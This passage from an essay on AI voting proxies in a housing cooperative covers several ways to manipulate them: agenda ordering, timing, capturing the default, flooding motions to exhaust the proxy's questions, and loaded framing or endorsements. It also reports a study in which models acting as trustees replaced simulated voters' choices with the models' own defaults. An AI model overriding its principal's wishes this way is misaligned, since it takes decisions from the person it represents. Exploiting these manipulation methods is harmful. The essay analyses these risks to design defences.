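People may be more suspicious of bundles. *All or Nothing*, an experiment on ballot measures with several provisions, found a bias towards negative judgements, which was strongest on the most complex and least polarised issue. A proxy could check each provision separately and treat the whole motion as unaddressed if it has no instruction on an important one. It would then have to ask whether Maria would accept the mast to get the repairs, which is harder to answer than a question about either alone. It shouldn't reject bundles automatically, since the lease might pay for the repairs.

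Whoever sets the order of votes can exploit proxies even if they infer their principals' preferences perfectly. Suppose the cooperative is choosing one use for its roof, and its members rank the options as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 334 | Mast | Solar panels | Garden |
| 334 | Solar panels | Garden | Mast |
| 333 | Garden | Mast | Solar panels |

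A chair who wants the mast to win can hold the first vote between the panels and the garden. The panels win by 668 to 333, then lose to the mast by 667 to 334. A chair who wants the garden can hold the first vote between the mast and the panels. The mast wins, then loses to the garden by 667 to 334.

Members who rank the panels first can defeat the first plan by voting for the garden in the opening round. The garden then wins both votes, and these members get their second choice instead of their last. A proxy that predicts each vote separately would miss this. It could look ahead, but it would then cast a vote that contradicts Maria's ranking, and it would need to know how everyone else would vote.

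A chair can use timing against proxies that abstain or ask. If the mast vote takes place before the engineer has reported, more proxies will fall below their confidence thresholds and abstain. If the proxies of all 250 silent principals abstain and the other members vote 400 to 350 in favor, the mast will pass under a simple majority, even if all 250 would have opposed it. If the chair sets a two-day deadline, many principals won't reply to their proxies in time, and the fallback will decide their votes.

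### Capturing the default and using up the questions

A proxy that defaults to the status quo can be manipulated by changing what counts as the status quo. Suppose the board signs a provisional lease for the roof mast, then asks the members to vote on ending "the existing roof agreement". A proxy that votes against every change now votes to keep the mast. If a quarter of all votes follow this default, a motion to approve the mast needs support from more than two thirds of the other members. A motion to end the lease needs the same share, so once the lease is signed, the mast can stay with the support of only one third.

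A model may not detect the switch. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine models on questions with built-in assumptions, some of them false, and describes models as reasoning from the false ones. A model could have good average accuracy but almost no consistency across combinations of framing. An operator can avoid relying on the motion's wording by defining the status quo as whatever was in force on a fixed date, such as the last annual meeting. But the proxy will then treat legitimate recent decisions as changes too, and may vote to undo an emergency repair contract.

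Someone who can file motions can use up a proxy's questions by flooding the ballot. Suppose Maria allows five questions a year, and her proxy asks whenever it estimates that an answer is worth more than $2. In January, a supporter of the mast files five motions on subjects she has never mentioned, each with about $300 at stake for her. The proxy has no idea how she would vote on them, assumes a pivot probability of 0.01, and expects a 95% chance of voting correctly after she answers. It therefore values each answer at $2.70 and uses all five questions before the mast comes to a vote in March. It must then guess, abstain or follow a default, and the supporter can word the mast motion to suit whichever fallback it uses.

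This works only if the proxy overestimates how close the five votes will be. If nearly everyone will reject the motions, the pivot probability might be 0.0005, and an answer would be worth about 14 cents. A proxy can also save some questions for later in the year, although it will then sometimes guess on a motion it should have asked about. The cooperative could limit how many motions each member may file, but that would also restrict members with several real complaints.

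### What the defences cost

One defence is to have the proxies vote on a short, neutral restatement of what the motion would do, without seeing the drafter's text. Chen and colleagues did something similar with the parliamentary motions, using only the clauses that proposed an action because the introductions often contained persuasive language. A restatement would also remove concealed text, if whoever writes it works only from what a human reader can see.

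But restating a question also involves choosing words. Yost's simpler question got more support than the official one, so switching from one to the other could change a result. If one office writes the restatement for 250 proxies, its mistakes can affect 250 votes, and lobbyists will target that office. Removing the introduction may also remove something Maria would want considered, such as the engineer's opinion of the roof. Having supporters and opponents agree on the text would help, but it takes time, and they may disagree about what the lease allows.

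Hall recommends that agents discount claims about who supports a proposal and focus on what it would require. That would probably have stopped both of his attacks. But ignoring every endorsement can also make a proxy less accurate. In the tests by Mammen and colleagues, a correct endorsement from a physician raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 38 percentage points, slightly more than a wrong one lowered it. On those figures, the model does better with endorsements than without them if more than about 48% of them are right. Endorsements also made human voters less sensitive to wording, so a proxy that ignores them may depend more on the drafter's text.

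A better rule is to ignore endorsements that the proxy can't verify. It can check whether an asset manager has published its support, but it can't easily check a claim that "most of your neighbours are in favour". Verification takes time, and the rule excludes honest endorsements from people who haven't published them. Even a verified endorsement helps Maria only if the endorser shares her goals.

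The proxy can also vote on several paraphrases of a motion and ask Maria when its answers differ. A guess that changes with the wording is probably close to a coin toss, so on a motion like the one on the mast, asking is worth nearly the full $4.50 and abstaining gives up very little. Suppose a proxy faces 40 unaddressed motions a year and paraphrases reverse its votes as often as loaded terms did in the tests by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues. It would find a conflict on about two motions with a closed model and about seven with an open-weight one, which would exceed Maria's limit of five questions. If the proxy abstains once it reaches that limit, a drafter who expects Maria to vote no can make the motion ambiguous on purpose to get an abstention instead.

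A proxy can resolve some conflicts between its answers without asking its principal. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) describes combining a model's answers across wordings, and *Utility Engineering* found that averaging over both orders of the options described models' preferences much better. This takes only computing time, but it removes just the errors that differ between versions. If every paraphrase repeats a false claim, all of them can produce the same wrong vote.

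The proxy can catch that by deleting each claim it can't verify and voting again. In Hall's Disney trial, removing the claims about investors would have changed the vote, and the agent could have reported that its recommendation depended on them. The proxy should do this before it asks Maria anything. If it copies the ballot's description of the mast into its question, she will read the drafter's wording too, and she may be no better at resisting it than her proxy.

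## Whether an inferred vote is authorised

Suppose Maria's proxy is not misled by the drafter's wording, guesses that she would favour the mast, and votes yes. She comes home from holiday, reads the lease and agrees. She could still object that she never told the proxy to vote, and her objection would hold even though the proxy guessed correctly. Similarly, a neighbour would have no right to fill in her ballot without asking, even if he guessed her vote correctly.

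### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued about how much a representative may decide for other people. A delegate follows constituents' instructions, while a trustee judges what is in their interests. When Maria has stated no view on an issue, a strict delegate can only ask her or abstain. A trustee may infer her vote, and may even vote for what would serve her when she would probably vote the other way.

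Researchers who build AI representatives often use "delegate" more loosely, for a system that votes as the person would have voted. Suppose the lease would save Maria $30 a month, but she dislikes masts enough to vote against it anyway. A strict delegate without instructions casts no vote. A looser delegate votes no if it predicts her correctly, and a trustee who thinks the money matters more votes yes. Both the looser delegate and the trustee need her permission to vote, because her unexpressed wish doesn't count as an instruction.

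The best-known defence of trustees is Burke's *Speech to the electors of Bristol*, given in November 1774 after the city's voters had chosen him for Parliament. He told them that a representative owes them his judgement and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". In the extract published by the University of Chicago Press, he also makes the practical argument that binding instructions would settle a matter before Parliament had debated it, perhaps three hundred miles from where anyone could hear the arguments.

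Burke was defending a representative who disagrees with his instructions. Maria has given none, which makes her case easier for a trustee because there is no opinion of hers to override. His practical reason applies less well here, because Maria can read the engineer's report as the proxy can, and she knows the building. Burke also called himself "deeply answerable" for any abuse of his judgement. A proxy has no seat or reputation to lose, although its operator does.

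Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), thought that neither side had the whole truth. She defined representing people as acting in their interest while being responsive to them. A representative may act without instructions, but should not persistently go against people's wishes without a good explanation. The people must also be able to act and judge for themselves, or the representative is merely taking care of them. By this standard, a proxy that infers Maria's votes can represent her if she can object and her objections change what it does. Even if it always picks the right side, a proxy that votes for years without telling her is closer to a guardian.

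### Interests that have not yet formed

Maria may have no settled view of the mast for the proxy to respond to. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, Mansbridge (1999) discusses "uncrystallized interests", which people have not yet worked out, often because the issue is new. She argues that descriptive representatives, who share a group's experience, serve it better in these cases because they communicate better with its members and know from their own lives what a new question means for them. For example, Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black member of the US Senate in 1993, persuaded it not to renew a patent on an emblem containing the Confederate flag. The patent had not been an issue in her election, so her voters had given her no instructions about it.

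An AI proxy isn't like Maria in this way. It pays no rent and has never lived through drilling on a roof. It has learned from the writing of people who have, and it can often say what a tenant in her position might worry about. But the digital twins described earlier resembled a typical person with their principal's demographics more than they resembled the principal. Learning from other people's writing is therefore a poor substitute for experience when the question is how Maria differs from people like her.

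The proxy might do better at communication. It is available at any hour, and Maria may tell it about her unpaid rent when she wouldn't tell the board. This helps only if the proxy talks to her, so it is a reason to ask. Mansbridge also expects descriptive representatives to improve deliberation. Moseley-Braun changed other senators' minds, which a proxy that only submits a ballot can't do.

In *Contingent Yes Revisited*, Mansbridge stresses that how much a representative needs to resemble the people represented depends on context, including distrust between groups, a history of subordination and uncrystallized interests. A motion about the stairwell hardly calls for such likeness. For the vote on the mast, Maria might prefer a neighbour on her floor to a language model as her substitute, even if the neighbour is generally worse at predicting her votes.

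### What happened when models acted as trustees

A trustee without Maria's experience has to get its idea of her interests from another source. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested where language models get their idea of a person's interests. They had a model write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, then had four models from OpenAI and Anthropic vote on 15 policies on their behalf. Ten of the policies were on contested topics, such as immigration and the minimum wage. The other five were on topics where experts largely agree, including vaccination and carbon emissions.

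The delegate prompts asked how the person would vote. The trustee prompts didn't ask for a vote at all. They asked the model to score, from 0 to 100, how good it would be for the person if the policy passed and if it failed. Some prompts asked for a short-term and a long-term score, and others for scores over six five-year periods. In the simpler version, a formula combined the two scores for each outcome:

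*U* = *αu*<sub>short</sub> + (1 − *α*)*u*<sub>long</sub>.

The vote went to the outcome with the higher *U*. One imaginary voter was a Republican in poor health who supported her daughter and grandchildren. As her delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believed in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored the pension at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, compared with 50 and 40 without it, and so voted yes.

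The weight *α* can decide the vote. For a Republican arts manager with elderly parents, Claude scored universal healthcare at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, compared with 75 and 50 without it. If the short term gets 30% of the weight, the trustee votes for the policy by 65.5 to 57.5. If it gets 70%, the trustee votes against it by 67.5 to 59.5. Whoever sets *α* therefore makes a choice that the principal might want to make herself.

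Fulay and colleagues also asked each model, without any biography, whether it would support each policy. On the contested policies, trustee votes that favoured the long term matched these default answers more often than delegate votes did. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its default for 57% of voters when it acted as a delegate and 72% when it acted as a trustee. For GPT-4o, the figure rose from 63% to 83%. Averaged over the models, the change was very uneven.

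| Imaginary voters | Delegate votes matching the model's default | Trustee votes matching the model's default |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

For the figure to rise from 19% to 62%, the trustee must have reversed at least 43 of every 100 votes that the delegate cast on behalf of Republicans. The defaults were mostly liberal, so people who disagreed with the model lost the most votes they would have recognised as their own.

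On the policies with an expert consensus, the trustees usually moved towards the experts' position, which was also the models' default. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was an exception. As a trustee, it voted to raise tariffs in about 97% of cases when the statement favoured raising them, and to keep them low in every case when the statement favoured that. The two larger models moved towards their defaults under both wordings of most contested policies, so a tendency to agree with any statement doesn't explain their results.

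The study doesn't show whether the trustees served anyone well. The pension might have made the sick Republican better off, but she doesn't exist, so nobody can ask whether she would have been grateful or furious. Voting against a benefit also doesn't show that she misunderstood it, since she may care more about self-reliance than money. The trustee prompts focused on what was good for her and left little room for a principle that leaves her worse off in some way. The models are also old now, and newer ones may have different defaults.

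The vote on the mast depends partly on fact and partly on taste. These results give some support for letting the proxy judge whether the roof will hold, if engineers agree. But a proxy acting as a trustee might well cast Maria's vote according to the model's opinion on whether lower rent is worth an uglier view. Fulay and colleagues say that users should know when a system acts as a trustee. That seems like the minimum, since otherwise Maria would take the vote for a prediction of how she would have voted.

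### Voting as an act

*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives a reason to think that authority still matters even when predictions are good. When people vote, they "determine themselves how their preferences are quantified". Maria wants low rent, a sound roof and an open view, and before she votes these wishes need not add up to a yes or a no. By voting yes, she decides that the rent counts for more. A proxy that predicts her vote may therefore be reporting a decision she hasn't made. On this view, her vote is like accepting a job, which a friend can't do for her even if the friend is certain she would accept.

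Revel and Pénigaud mainly argue against governments that would replace elections with an AI system's account of what the public wants. They compare this to Multivac, the computer in Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, which interviews a single voter and then decides who should run the country. They object that nobody could check whether such a system gave everyone equal weight, and that it couldn't be held accountable for its decisions. The objection about equal weight applies less to a voting proxy, because the proxy casts one ballot, the cooperative counts it like any other, and Maria can compare it with her own view. But the proxy also decides what her preference counts for, which Revel and Pénigaud think a voter does for herself.

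How serious this objection is depends on why the principal is silent. If she has already made up her mind, the proxy would be reporting a decision she forgot to pass on. If she doesn't care, the objection doesn't apply. It is most serious when she would form a view if she thought about it, because the proxy then takes the decision away from her.

#### Consent given in advance

Just as Maria could authorise an agent to sign a contract for her, she could decide today that her proxy will vote on any motion she hasn't considered according to its best guess of how she would vote. That decision is hers, and she can answer for it to her neighbours. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an agent on these terms, with each owner deciding how much freedom the agent has and when to step in.

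This seems to me the best available answer, but it covers only what Maria understood when she agreed. Revel and Pénigaud argue that people can't commit themselves to something they don't understand, and nobody fully understands how a language model reaches its answer. That standard is too strict, since shareholders don't know how a human proxy's mind works either. Maria does need to know roughly how often the proxy is wrong, whether it predicts her vote or judges her interests, and what it does when she doesn't reply. If the operator promised 90% accuracy and delivers 62%, she agreed to something else. She also has to hear this before she agrees, unlike Bristol's voters, who heard Burke's speech after the poll had closed.

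Her consent can't bind the other members, so the cooperative has to agree to inferred votes too. Some members of the Arbitrum DAO complained that the DAO had never agreed to them for Event Horizon's agents.

#### The power to revoke

Maria's consent means more if she can withdraw it. Under state law, American shareholders can cancel a human proxy's authority by signing a new proxy form with a later date, according to the Federal Register's *Universal Proxy* (2021). A federal banking regulation, *Form of proxies* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), generally requires proxies to be revocable at will and without conditions.

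This protects Maria's later votes, but it protects her vote on the mast only if she learns of the guess while she can still change the vote, so the proxy has to tell her beforehand. Even then, her failure to object is weak evidence of approval, as silence was on Habermolt. The power to revoke can't replace consent she never gave, though it can keep existing consent up to date.

#### Abstention doesn't represent her either

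If the proxy abstains, Maria's view has no influence on the decision about the mast, and under some voting rules her silence counts as a no vote. So an operator can't claim that abstaining always respects her wishes.

This is a good reason for Maria to authorise guesses, but the proxy still needs her authorisation. Similarly, her neighbour would need her permission to open her post while she was away, even if she might otherwise miss an important letter.

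### How the law treats a human proxy's discretion

American law sets out what human proxies may do when shareholders give no instructions. Under SEC Rule 14a-4, reproduced by FindLaw, the form that shareholders sign must generally let them approve, reject or abstain on each listed matter. If they leave a choice blank, the human proxy may still vote their shares, provided the form shows in bold type how the proxy will vote. This is called discretionary authority, but it works much like a default because the human proxy has announced the vote in advance.

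A human proxy's authority comes from the shareholder's signature and doesn't depend on guessing her wishes correctly. The SEC's *Proxy Rules and Schedules 14A/14C* (2025), a set of staff answers, explains that a signed form with no choices marked gives the human proxy discretion. But if five board seats are open in a contested election and the shareholder marks only three names, the human proxy may not fill the other two, because she has made a choice. If she marks six names, the human proxy can't vote her shares in that election, although they can still count towards the quorum. Some intermediaries contact shareholders to correct such a form, which the staff call a "helpful practice".

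The law allows more freedom on matters that nobody could have listed. At an annual meeting, the company's human proxies may generally use their judgement on a proposal that reached the company too late. Unless the company's own rules set a deadline, "too late" normally means less than 45 days before the anniversary of the date it sent out the previous year's voting papers. The company must state in the papers that the proxies have this power, and typical wording given by the law firm Tucker Ellis leaves such matters to the judgement of the persons voting. If the proposal arrived in time, the company must describe it and say how it intends to vote. The company can lose its discretion altogether if the proposer undertakes to send forms to enough shareholders to carry the proposal.

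The mast is on the ballot in advance, so under this model Maria's proxy should tell her how it will vote if she doesn't answer. It could use its own judgement only on matters such as a motion that a member raises during the meeting. If she had never signed anything, it could not vote for her.

The rule also makes the shareholder's marked choices binding and limits each form to one meeting. Under a related rule, in eCFR's *Presentation of information in proxy statement*, authority over matters still to be determined should stay, where practicable, "within limits reasonably related to the need for discretionary authority". An AI proxy can message Maria in seconds, so it usually needs less discretion than a human proxy who had to write to thousands of shareholders by post.

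These rules are a useful model, but they mostly guarantee notice. The human proxies often work for the company's management, and a shareholder who signs a blank form may simply be giving management her vote. The rules cover companies that report to the SEC, so Maria's cooperative would probably have to write its own.

### An advance instruction

The cooperative could require each member to complete an advance instruction before a proxy may infer anything. The instruction would list the subjects on which the proxy must never guess, set how confident it must be to guess on the rest, and specify what it does when it can't reach the member. It would also require a record of which votes were guesses. Maria's instruction might read as follows.

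> 1. You may vote for me until the end of the next annual meeting. I can cancel this at any time, and if I vote myself, my vote replaces yours.
> 2. Never guess my vote on board elections, evictions, or anything that could commit the building for more than ten years, counting renewals. Ask me. If I don't answer by the day before the vote, ask Rosa on my floor and vote as she says. If she doesn't answer, don't vote.
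> 3. Don't vote on colours or decoration.
> 4. On everything else, predict how I would vote, not what would be good for me. Vote if you are at least 75% sure. Otherwise ask me, up to five times a year.
> 5. If I don't answer or you have no questions left, abstain. If an abstention would count as a vote against, cast your best guess.
> 6. Tell me about each guess two days before you submit it. Keep a list of all my votes that shows which I gave you, which Rosa decided and which you guessed, with your confidence and evidence.

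Rule 2 covers the mast because the lease would run for twenty years. Maria could have told the proxy to vote against such commitments, but she wants to be asked first, with her neighbour Rosa as the fallback. Rosa resembles Maria in a way the proxy doesn't, because she would hear the drilling too, but she would have to agree to the job and the cooperative would have to allow it. A proxy with 75% confidence may vote on the repair fund, but it must ask about the bicycle room, where it has no idea what Maria would want.

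The 75% threshold treats a wrong vote as three times as bad as a right vote is good. It protects Maria only if the proxy's confidence is calibrated, which she can't check by reading the instruction. Rule 5 drops the threshold when an abstention would count against the motion, because the proxy then affects the result even if it abstains. Some people would still prefer to abstain, and they could delete that sentence.

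The words "counting renewals" prevent the telephone company from getting around the rule with a nine-year lease that renews automatically. Other gaps will remain, since Maria can't foresee every motion, and the proxy will have to interpret words such as "commit". If the proxy isn't sure whether rule 2 applies, it should assume that it does. Maria will get some unnecessary questions as a result, but if the proxy wrongly assumed that the rule didn't apply, it would use an authority she had expressly withheld.

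An operator could undermine all of this through the design of the form. If guessing is already switched on when Maria opens the app, her failure to switch it off is weak evidence that she authorised it. The banking regulation forbids making a proxy part of another document, such as an account card, and requires the label "Revocable Proxy" in bold type of at least 18 points. An operator could likewise put the instruction on its own page and leave guessing off until she turns it on. Because of the one-year limit in rule 1, she also has to review the instruction after a year, which takes a few minutes.

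The record lets Maria hold the proxy to account, but the proxy should write it before each vote. Revel and Pénigaud warn that language models readily produce plausible reasons for whatever they have done. If the proxy notes in advance that it is 78% sure and is relying on her wish for low rents, Maria has something to check. An explanation it writes after she complains may have little to do with how it chose.

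The cooperative could publish the number of inferred votes without naming anyone. If a motion would have passed with or without the guesses, members would know that the guesses hadn't decided it. If the guesses had reversed the result, the cooperative could put the motion to a second vote and ask those 250 members directly.
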